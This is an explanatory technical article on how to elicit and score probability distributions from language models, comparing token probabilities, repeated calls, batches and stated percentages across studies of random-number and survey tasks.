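# Asking language models for probability distributions: stated answers, sampled answers and stored knowledge

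## Which distribution is being asked for, and how an answer is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text and picking one. Researchers now want other probabilities from these models, such as how a population would split on a survey question or how likely an event is. Some want a series of random choices in set proportions. They can read the model's own probabilities, collect many answers and count them, or ask the model to write out the percentages, but these methods often give different results.

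Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report an extreme case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, one answer per call, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Sampling at those odds would produce that result about once in 10³¹ attempts. When they asked for the distribution itself, GPT-4o wrote A 0.70, B 0.30. Whether it has the distribution right depends on which distribution the question is about and what counts as an answer.

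### From tokens to answers

A model reads its input as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From these it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Software then draws one token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. At a given temperature, the relative probabilities of two candidate answers depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0.85 gives roughly a 70/30 split at temperature 1, 60/40 at temperature 2 and 85/15 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the higher-scoring token approaches 1. Developers usually report token probabilities as logarithms, called "log-probabilities"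 or "logprobs".

A token's probability is not yet an answer's probability. "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" are different strings with the same meaning, and each takes some of the probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, made this point about GPT-3: its log-probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, which is not uncertainty about the claim. The remedy, in principle, is to add up every reply that amounts to the same answer. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define a model's output distribution this way:

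$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of the whole reply $y$, and $\varphi$ is a rule that extracts the answer $x$ from it. The sum is short for one-letter answers, but free text has too many possible replies to list, so one has to sample.

Training shapes these probabilities in two stages. The first, pretraining, fits them to a huge body of text and produces a base model. If pretraining worked perfectly, the model's probabilities would match how often each continuation follows a given passage in that kind of text. Developers then post-train the model on examples of good replies, and usually also with rewards for replies that people prefer or that pass some check. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that such a reward is given to a single reply, never to a distribution of replies. If training used only this reward, the model would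 maximize it by putting all its probability on the best-scoring reply. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which reduces this effect.

### Four things "the distribution" can mean

The prompt may give the distribution, as with GPT-4o's 70/30. Stating it back takes little more than copying, so a correct statement shows that the model can read the prompt but is no evidence of knowledge about the world.

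The requested distribution may be a frequency in the world, such as the share of Americans who hold an opinion, or how often a certain make of coin lands heads. The model then has to supply the numbers itself. GPT-4o stated distributions it was given almost perfectly, but was much less accurate when Jang and colleagues asked it to state how respondents had answered 100 real survey questions. Its average error rose from 0.03 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The share of people who hold a belief also differs from the probability that the belief is true. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. Ten percent is the right number for a model that predicts the poll, but far too high for the probability that the Earth is flat.

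A third possibility is a frequency in the training text. Pretraining teaches this frequency directly, but it differs from the frequency in the world because people seldom write down what everyone knows. For instance, language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Finally, the question may be about the model's own output distribution, meaning how often the model would give each answer if it received the same prompt many times. The answer "A 0.70, B 0.30" exactly matches the distribution stated in GPT-4o's prompt, but as a forecast of GPT-4o's own answers it is off by 30 percentage points, because the model answers A every time.

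Even for an ideal reasoner, the probability of giving an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone has to guess the next toss. Saying "heads" every time is right 70% of the time, while saying "heads" on a random 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). So a model that aims for accuracy should put all its probability on heads, even though it estimates the chance of heads at 0.7. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error, because the probability of giving an answer is not meant to equal the probability that the answer is correct. Their argument applies when the prompt asks for a best guess, but not to GPT-4o's 200 A's, because that prompt asked for a random draw.

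### Ways of getting a distribution out

| Method | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to log-probabilities; answers that one token can tell apart | One call, with no sampling noise |
| Independent draws | Text access; a rule for sorting replies into answers | One call per draw, usually hundreds |
| Batch draws | Text access; a model that can keep to a long list | One long reply, in which later draws depend on earlier ones |
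| Stated distribution | Text access; normally a list of the possible answers | One short reply |
| Probe | The model's internal activations; many examples with known distributions | Labelled data and a training run, then one pass per question |

Token probabilities measure the output distribution for a given prompt directly, and independent draws measure it by counting. Batch draws measure something different, because the earlier numbers are in the model's context and it can correct for having written too many low ones. A batch therefore can't show whether a model can draw independently, so Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, collected 1,000 numbers from each of 11 models in both ways. A stated distribution involves no drawing. A probe, which is a small predictor trained on the model's activations, doesn't use the model's written answer.

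The choice of method can reverse a comparison between models even when the target distribution is the same. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from a Pew survey, using two methods to estimate the distribution of human answers. In one task, the model repeatedly answered as a single interviewee, and another model sorted the free-text replies into the survey's options. In the other, it wrote out the population's percentages. For Qwen3-14B, post-training raised the error of the simulated interviews from 0.263 to 0.458 but slightly lowered the error of the written percentages, from 0.236 to 0.213. The sorting step was imperfect (its agreement with a human expert was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), though the interview error rose after post-training in all three pairs.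 The improvement in written percentages was less consistent, and the smallest pair showed none.

### Two distances

The errors quoted so far are total variation distances. For a target distribution $P$ and an answer $Q$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of answers. If TV is 0.1, the estimated share of people who chose one of a given set of options is off by at most ten percentage points.

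TV ignores order. If the options run from "very worried" to "not at all worried", mistaking "very" for "somewhat" costs as much as mistaking "very" for "not at all". The Wasserstein distance (strictly, the 1-Wasserstein or earth mover's distance) counts how far probability has to travel. Zhao and colleagues compute it as the area between the two cumulative distributions. For $K$ ordered options one step apart, the area becomes a sum:

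$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|$$

$F_P(k)$ is the share of $P$ that falls on the first $k$ options. Take an invented survey question on which people split 40/30/20/10, and four attempts to match them:

| | Very worried | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | TV | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey result | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Near miss | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
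| Far miss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All on "very" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The uniform guess differs from the survey by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. These differences add up to 0.40, and TV is half of that, 0.20. The survey's cumulative shares are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, against 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for the uniform guess, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50. The near miss and the far miss have the same TV, but the far miss has a larger Wasserstein distance because it moves a tenth of the population three steps instead of one.

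Whether a model looks better than guessing can depend on which of the two distances is used. In the simulated interviews of Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in 11 of 21 on TV, because they were putting probability on options near the right ones rather than on the right ones themselves.

Wasserstein distance makes no sense for options without an order, such as colours, and its size depends on the scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sums over a ten-point scale, where the maximum distance is 9. Other researchers rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1, which makes the maximum 1. A distance of 0.5 is a modest error in the first case and a large one in the second, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

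### Why a perfect sampler still has an error

Suppose the target distribution is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and a model that samples from it exactly is scored after a single draw. The observed distribution is either all A, which is 0.3 from the target, or all B, which is 0.7 from it, so the average distance is 0.42. A model that always outputs A has a distance of 0.3, so it scores better on one draw than the model that samples correctly.

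More draws fix this, slowly. For $n$ independent draws from a target $q$, and $n$ not too small, the expected error of a perfect sampler is about

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\sum_x \sqrt{q(x)\,(1-q(x))}$$

For the four-option question above, this is 0.12 with 30 draws, 0.05 with 200 and 0.02 with 1,000. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured 0.115 for 30 perfect draws on real survey questions, which is very close to the formula's value. For the 70/30 target with 200 draws, it is 0.026, so chance does not explain GPT-4o's error of 0.300.

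Sampling noise increases the distance measured from 30 draws but doesn't affect a stated distribution, so a comparison between them should allow for it. Targets with many possible answers produce more noise, so raw TV values from different targets aren't directly comparable. Arabi and colleagues therefore report "excess TV", the measured distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws.

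Zhao and colleagues describe the error of independent draws as a fixed mismatch plus noise that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so extra draws reduce only the noise. Some researchers also run a significance test for whether the draws could have come from the target. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 draws per target for this test. With that many draws, the test can detect quite small biases, so a failed test shows that a mismatch exists but not how large it is.

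Survey targets are noisy too, since they come from a finite number of people. Some demographic groups in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* have hundreds of respondents, but a group may have as few as 15. If only 15 people had answered the invented question, their answers would differ from the population's true split by about 0.17, nearly as much as a uniform guess does. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) estimates this noise floor by resampling the human data 100 times and measuring how far each resample is from the original. The floor is a Wasserstein distance of around 0.1, against 0.2 for a uniform guess, so a model with half the uniform guess's error has already reached the noise floor on that data.

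### Two guesses that need no knowledge

An error of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how an uninformed guess would score. The uniform guess gives every option the same probability, so it requires knowing only the number of options. The single-answer guess puts all the probability on one option, as a collapsed model does. Its TV is one minus the share of people who chose that option.

Whether the uniform guess or "always A" is harder to beat depends on how people split. On a 70/30 target, the uniform guess scores 0.2 and "always A" scores 0.3, so GPT-4o's 200 answers were further from the target than a fair coin would be. On a 90/10 target, the uniform guess scores 0.4 and "always A" scores 0.1. A collapsed model will therefore score misleadingly well on a benchmark full of lopsided questions, as will a model that hedges everything if most questions are evenly split.

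Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets of human answers, build the uniform guess into the score:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution. A perfect answer gets 100 and a uniform guess gets 0. The near miss in the table above would get 50, and "all on very" would get −200. When people split evenly, the formula divides by zero, so in practice the denominator is an average over the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models in 2025. The best scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero, so a user would have done better to assume an even split than to use those ten. They read token probabilities from base models and asked post-trained models to state a distribution, on the grounds that each kind of model does best that way. A gap on this benchmark between a base model and its post-trained version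 therefore reflects both the difference between the models and the difference in method.

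## Reading the model's own output: token probabilities, repeated calls and batches

A single call can give a whole distribution for a multiple-choice question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. The prompt gives the question, lists the options labelled A, B, C and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher reads the probability that each option letter is the next token, then divides each probability by their total so that the results add up to 1. With two options, if "A" has probability 0.42 and "B" has 0.18, the distribution is 70% A and 30% B.

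The division ignores the other 0.40, which belongs to tokens such as "The", the start of a reply like "The answer is B". It assumes that those replies would also split 70/30. Probabilities of 0.0042 and 0.0018 would give the same split, but they total only 0.006, which is much weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) therefore reports the total probability of all valid answers separately, as "containment".

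Many providers hide most of the probabilities. OpenAI's interface showed Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only the five most probable tokens. When an option letter was not among the five, the researchers gave it the smallest visible probability or all the probability left over, whichever was less. The true value can't be higher than that, so this tends to overstate rare answers. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, commercial interfaces now rarely expose option probabilities, so the method is mainly usable with models whose weights are public.

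When the answers are words instead of letters, a single token may not distinguish them. In an example from Gu and colleagues, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of "move left" is the probability of "move" times the probability of "left" after "move". The researcher also has to add up the probabilities of the different wordings of each answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" loses probability to "PC" even when only "computer" is an option.

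*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition for skipping this sum. If all the other strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, they can't change which option comes first. This is enough to mark a quiz, but not to measure a distribution. If "heads" has 0.55, "tails" 0.35 and other strings 0.10, heads must come first, but its share could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65.

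### Order and labels of the options

Models favour some option letters whatever stands behind them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a census questionnaire, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They shuffled the options behind the letters, using every possible order where that was practical, and measured how far the letter A exceeded its fair share:

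$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

$P(\text{"A"})$ is the average over all the orders, and $k$ is the number of options. A model that responded only to content would score 0, since each answer is labeled A equally often. All the models were substantially biased. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models. Because of this bias, reversing the two options in the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

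The bias remained when the researchers moved the option labelled A away from the top of the list, so position there doesn't fully explain it. *GYROval* describes the size of such biases as well established but their direction as disputed, since each model has its own preferred label.

The usual remedy is to average each answer's probability over all the orders in which the answers can be listed. After this adjustment, the base models in the census study gave the possible answers to each question nearly equal probabilities. Americans' answers are split almost evenly between male and female on the question about sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the models' adjusted probabilities barely differed between the two questions.

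Averaging itself pushes answers towards uniform, though. Suppose the content of a two-option question would by itself give a 70/30 split (a score gap of 0.85), and the letter A adds 2 to the score of whichever answer it labels. The preferred answer then gets 95% when it is labelled A (a gap of 2.85) and 24% when it is labelled B (a gap of −1.15). The average is 59/41, and a much stronger letter bias would bring it close to 50/50. Averaging the score gaps instead of the probabilities recovers 0.85, and so the original 70/30 split, provided that the letter bias is a fixed addition to the score. Averaging is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the larger base models had a weaker letter bias and were also nearly uniform.

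### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a reasoning trace, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The probability of answer $x$ to prompt $q$ is then a sum over every trace $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(x \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(x \mid q, r)$$

Reading the token probabilities after one reasoning trace gives only the last factor, the probability of each answer given that trace. Suppose a model is asked for a random digit, chooses each digit in a tenth of its traces, and then writes down its choice. Its answers are uniformly distributed, but after any single trace one digit has a probability near 1. For this reason Gu and colleagues counted final answers instead of reading probabilities after a trace, and switched the reasoning off when they wanted token probabilities.

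One could also average the last factor over many traces. This estimates the right quantity and is never noisier than counting answers. But if each trace almost determines the answer, the factor is always close to 0 or 1, and averaging it is little better than counting answers.

However, a reasoning trace doesn't always determine the answer. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning describes a call to an internal random number generator that returned 3. The model had no such generator, and it then answered 8.

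### Counting repeated calls

When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of independent calls that return an answer estimates its probability. This estimate sums over the wordings and reasoning traces that lead to the answer. Rare answers need many calls. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 calls.

Random numbers make a convenient test because everyone agrees on the correct distribution. Jang and colleagues made 200 calls per task. They got 42 in 78% of requests for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10. Coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. Answers stayed concentrated when 42 was forbidden, with 37 making up 52% of them.

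Other models have similar favourites. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the entire distribution under a fixed prompt, without sampling from it. Among instruction-tuned models, the most probable number from 1 to 5 was 3 in 30 of 33 combinations of model and condition, and from 1 to 10 it was 7 in 28 of 33. The models agreed less on numbers from 1 to 100, where the top choice was most often 42.

Gu and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two of Google's Gemini models on three targets each, with 1,024 calls per target. They used goodness-of-fit tests, which give a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much as the model did. For the digits 0 to 9 they used the chi-square test, which compares each digit's count with the expected count. For continuous targets they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which is based on the largest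 gap between two cumulative distributions. Every p-value was practically zero. The highest, for Gemini 3.0 Pro on a bell curve, was about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

The errors were big enough to see in a plot. The models overproduced 7, 42 and values from the middle of the range. On the bell curve, Qwen3-14B produced values about half a standard deviation from the mean more often than values at the mean, which should be the most common.

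A word's position in the prompt also mattered. A model favoured "up" when the prompt offered "left, right, up, down, fire", but favoured "left" and "right" when the order was "up, down, left, right, fire". In both cases, the third word was among those favoured.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the bias was already in the token probabilities. They told models to give a digit immediately, and then they read the probabilities of the first token. A perfect sampler would give each digit a probability of 10%.

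| Model | Most probable digit | Least probable digit | TV from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66.2% | under 0.01% | 0.77 |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 13.6% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think, post-trained | 69.4% | 0.02% | 0.65 |

The base models' output is far closer to uniform than that of the post-trained versions, though still not uniform. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* found a change in the same direction in all 15 usable pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

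Such a bias is costly when an opponent can learn it. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers per request, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the patrol's habits attacks the server it inspects least, and succeeds with probability

$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server $i$ receives. The smallest of four shares is at most 1/4, so the attacker's success rate is at least 75%, and only an even split keeps it that low. Against Gemini 3 Flash the rate was 96.6%, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 99.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 70% of its inspections at one server and 30% at another, leaving two almost unguarded. The prompt had stated the correct strategy outright.

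### Separating decoding errors from wrong probabilities

A sample can miss its target because the model's probabilities are wrong or because the software draws from them badly. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) separates the two cases with a simulated coin. Suppose a model gives "Heads" 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), every toss comes up heads, and the total variation distance (TV) from a fair coin is 0.5. When Simmons drew at random from the same two probabilities, the TV was about 0.01. A model that gives "Heads" 0.9 fails under both rules. One that splits evenly between "H" and "T" fails only if the researcher's program doesn't count those as heads and tails.

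Comparing the draws with both the token probabilities and the target tells these apart. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The draws followed the token probabilities closely and both missed the target, so the error was in the probabilities rather than the decoding. Neither version reproduced the shape of a U-shaped distribution.

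Gu and colleagues could not fix the samples by changing the decoding settings either. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2, along with top-p and top-k, two settings that discard improbable tokens before the draw. For uniform targets, the p-values stayed close to zero at every setting, and the highest for the bell curve was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at temperature 1.8. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 also failed, and the models increasingly broke the answer format or gave enormous numbers. Zhao and colleagues varied temperature and top-p for GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3, and no setting gave consistently faithful samples.

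The reason is that temperature divides every score gap by the same number. In the digit test, OLMo3-7B-Think's most probable digit was roughly 3,000 times as probable as its least probable one, a score gap of about 8. Reducing that ratio to 1.5 takes a temperature of about 20. But at that temperature, a token whose score is 20 below the best still gets 37% as much probability as the best, and the vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so the model stops writing digits long before they become about equally likely.

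### Many samples in one reply

In a batch, the model draws each sample from a distribution that depends on the samples before it. In 2023, Renda and colleagues compared batches with single draws, using Meta's early LLaMA models and Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA. Their prompts contained up to ten examples from the target distribution. For single draws, they computed the probability of every possible next sample, and for batches, they let the model write ten more samples. The single draws were generally closer to the target, and the batches tended to become repetitive.

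Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested 15 distributions, from a 70/30 coin to curves with extreme outliers, with 1,000 samples each. A model passed a distribution if the goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value above 0.01. In batches, the median model passed one distribution and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. In independent calls, Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70/30 coin, and the other ten models passed none.

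These misses were large. On the coin, six of the 11 models were 0.31 or 0.32 from the target in independent calls, about the distance a model would get by giving the same answer every time. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, Wasserstein distances were mostly 0.1 or less in batches but 0.15 or more in independent calls. Answering 0.5 every time would give a distance of 0.25.

The two studies disagree about batches probably because their single draws had different information to work with. Renda and colleagues' prompts usually contained genuine samples, so even a single draw had a correct history to continue, whereas Zhao and colleagues' independent calls had no history. Zhao and colleagues' models were also post-trained, and a strong preference for one value distorts the results most when every call starts afresh. In a batch, that value soon appears in the text and the model can then produce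 other values.

The bias also appears in ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked each of six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B made C the correct answer in 54.6% of its questions and A in 4.5%, while GPT-4o made B correct in 46.8%. They also asked models to describe people for an image generator, with traits in specified proportions. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%, and Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats, although the prompt called for seven colours in equal proportions.

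To describe how a batch goes wrong as it gets longer, Zhao and colleagues split its error into correction and drift. Let $E(N)$ be the expected distance from the target after $N$ samples, and $N_0$ the shortest length tested. Correction is the largest improvement on the starting error so far, and drift is how much of that improvement the batch has since lost:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(N) = E(N_0) - \min_{n \le N} E(n), \qquad \mathrm{Drift}(N) = E(N) - \min_{n \le N} E(n)$$

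$$E(N) = E(N_0) - \mathrm{Corr}(N) + \mathrm{Drift}(N)$$

If the distance falls from 0.20 at 50 samples to 0.08 at 500, then climbs to 0.15 at 2,000, the correction is the drop of 0.12 and the drift is the later rise of 0.07. Zhao and colleagues attribute correction to the model's use of its earlier samples, and drift to deviations that build up over a long text. In their runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, the distance fell at first, then rose steadily beyond 1,000 samples.

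The equation holds for any error curve, so it can't show that either mechanism exists. A perfect sampler's distance also shrinks as its sample grows, so some of the "correction" is noise averaging out. Drift is better evidence of a fault, because a perfect sampler's expected drift is zero.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the distance rises gradually for independent calls, and they take this to mean that larger samples reveal a larger mismatch. That interpretation is doubtful because the output of an independent call can't depend on how many other calls are made, and for independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected distance never rises with the number of draws. A rise in a single run has to come from chance or from a change in the model being served. A larger sample does give the test more power to detect a mismatch that was there from the start.

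A batch can have the right proportions and still not be random. Gu and colleagues found that some batches of digits from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated every ten values. If each run of ten contains every digit once, the proportions are perfect but the sequence is predictable. Ten random digits would include every digit only about once in 2,800 tries. Goodness-of-fit tests check only the proportions, so a model that balances its counts passes them easily, and batch pass rates overstate how well models sample.

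Gu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they requested one digit per call and listed all the earlier digits in the prompt. The digits were close to uniform overall, but each was negatively correlated with those up to about ten draws earlier, because the model tended to jump away from recent digits. When the prompt showed only the latest digit, the model mostly alternated between 7 and a low digit (1 or 2). The first value in a batch, which has no earlier values to correct against, was also biased, and batches from a bell curve always began within a very narrow range.

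### Wider tests and newer models

*UnpredictaBench* extends these tests to 448 tasks built on 40 distributions. Some prompts name the distribution, while others describe a situation, such as inspecting six components with given failure rates, or show a short Python program and ask for one possible output. Other tasks involve shuffling lists or computing scenarios in which the order of events is uncertain. Abaskohi and colleagues called each model 100 times per task at temperature 1, with reasoning off. Their score, KS@N, is the percentage of tasks on which a KS test does not reject the first $N$ answers at a threshold of 0.0001.

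| Model | KS@2 | KS@20 | KS@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 94.9 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 87.0 | 58.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 63.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 33.8 | 4.7 |

Nearly every model gives plausible individual answers, so a user who reads only a few will notice nothing wrong. Size and general ability do not predict the ranking. Qwen3.5-2B, with two billion parameters, ranks above both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

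KS@100 is a lenient test, so a model that fails it is far from the target distribution. With 100 answers and a threshold of 0.0001, it allows a gap of about 0.22 between the cumulative distributions. A model that always answers "heads" would pass on a 90/10 coin and fail on a 70/30 one. Zhao and colleagues' KS test, with 1,000 samples and a threshold of 0.01, allows a gap of only about 0.07, so the pass rates from the two studies are not comparable.

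Abaskohi and colleagues also tried several ways of raising the scores. A higher temperature helped up to a point. On the text and code tasks, Nemotron 3 Super's average rose from 5% at temperature 0.1 to 34% at 1.0 and 40% at 1.2, and was no better at 1.5. Asking for ten values per call raised the average more, from 35% to 52%, but asking for 35 values raised it only to 41%. This fits the pattern of early correction followed by drift. However, Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse with lists of ten.

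Reasoning raised KS@100 by one to four points for three of the four models tested, and did not raise it for Qwen3.5-35B. That model's reasoning traces contained many different values, but its final answers kept repeating the same one. With 20 samples, its final answers passed 17% of the text and code tasks, while numbers extracted from its traces passed 47%. For Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek-V3.2, the final answers did much better than the numbers in the traces, so extracting samples from the reasoning would not help every model.

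*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) covers more recent models. On 1 September 2026, its researchers asked each of five systems, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5, for six numbers out of 49 in 200 separate requests. They report that the outputs were concentrated. The test is sensitive because there are almost 14 million possible tickets. With a perfect sampler, only about one in 700 sets of 200 calls would contain a repeated ticket, so even a few repeats are strong evidence of bias. But the providers don't disclose their default decoding settings, so the test can't distinguish an error in the models' probabilities from an effect of the decoding.

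### Converting a supplied random number

Gu and colleagues also checked whether models fail because they can't work with the target distribution. They put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and told the model to use it to draw from the target. In one case, given 0.639 and an even choice among seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple. For a bell curve, it looked for the value that had the given share of the curve below it (63.9% for 0.639).

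When each call included a new random number, the samples from larger models passed the tests. For uniform digits, Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all had the same p-value, 0.23, as one would expect if each model converted the same random numbers correctly. Sampling correctly from a bell curve required a model with at least 8 billion parameters. Gemini 3.0 Pro could also convert the numbers into samples from a mixture of two bell curves.

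So these models can work out which answer corresponds to a given random number, but they can't reliably generate the random number themselves. Gu and colleagues tested this by telling models to make up a random seed and work through a random number generator's steps from it. The models favoured certain seeds, and the samples were biased again.

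## Asking for the whole distribution in one answer: evidence from surveys and behaviour

A model that can convert a random number into a sample, but can't generate the number itself, might do better if the researcher asks for percentages instead. Ordinary software can then do any sampling. For a question with a fixed list of options, this takes one short reply and works with any model that returns text.

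### From prompt to distribution

The prompt gives the question and its options and asks what share of people chose each one. It also specifies a format for the answer, usually JSON, which programs can read. A typical reply is {A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%}.

The percentages don't always add up to 100. The usual fix is to divide each by the total, as with token probabilities. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, made each request three times, corrected the totals, averaged the results and discarded replies they couldn't use. Averaging had little effect because the three replies were similar, and it can't remove an error that all three share. Discarding replies is riskier because some of the smaller Llama models often refused to play a member of a demographic group, so their scores cover only the questions they answered.

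The prompt can also specify whose answers to estimate. Meister and colleagues compared prompts that named no group, prompts that named one (such as Democrats), and prompts that also gave the group's real percentages on five related questions. From the ten most similar questions, they picked the five with the most distinct answers so that the model couldn't copy a near-duplicate.

### Three output methods on the same surveys

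The benchmark that Meister and colleagues published in 2024 gave the knowledge-to-simulation gap its name. Its five models are now history (its GPT-4 is a version from June 2023), but it remains the standard comparison of the methods. It has three datasets:

- OpinionQA supplies 100 questions from Pew surveys on which American groups often disagree, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people.
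- GlobalOpinionQA supplies 100 questions from two international surveys, chosen because countries disagree about them.
- NYT Book Opinions is new. The researchers showed 346 people summaries of books from a collection of 235, and each person rated 26 of them on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to read.

Each model gave its answers both as a stated distribution and as a batch of 30 letters, such as ABBBAAB. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers also read the token probabilities of the option letters.

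They first checked the methods on a biased coin whose chance of heads was given in the prompt. GPT-4's token probabilities were far from that chance, but its stated distribution and its batches of 30 flips were close to it. The probability of heads changed from flip to flip within a batch, so the model got close to the right proportion without drawing each flip at the chance given in the prompt, much as in the batches of random numbers described earlier.

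On the surveys, every model was most accurate when it stated the distribution. The table gives the average total variation distance (TV) over the three datasets. Every prompt named a group, and half of the prompts also included example questions.

| Model | Stated | Batch of 30 | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | not available |
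| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

All the stated distributions and all the batches scored better than a uniform guess, which scores 0.363, while all the unscaled token probabilities scored worse. Many earlier studies of models' opinions relied on token probabilities and therefore underestimated how well models can describe a population.

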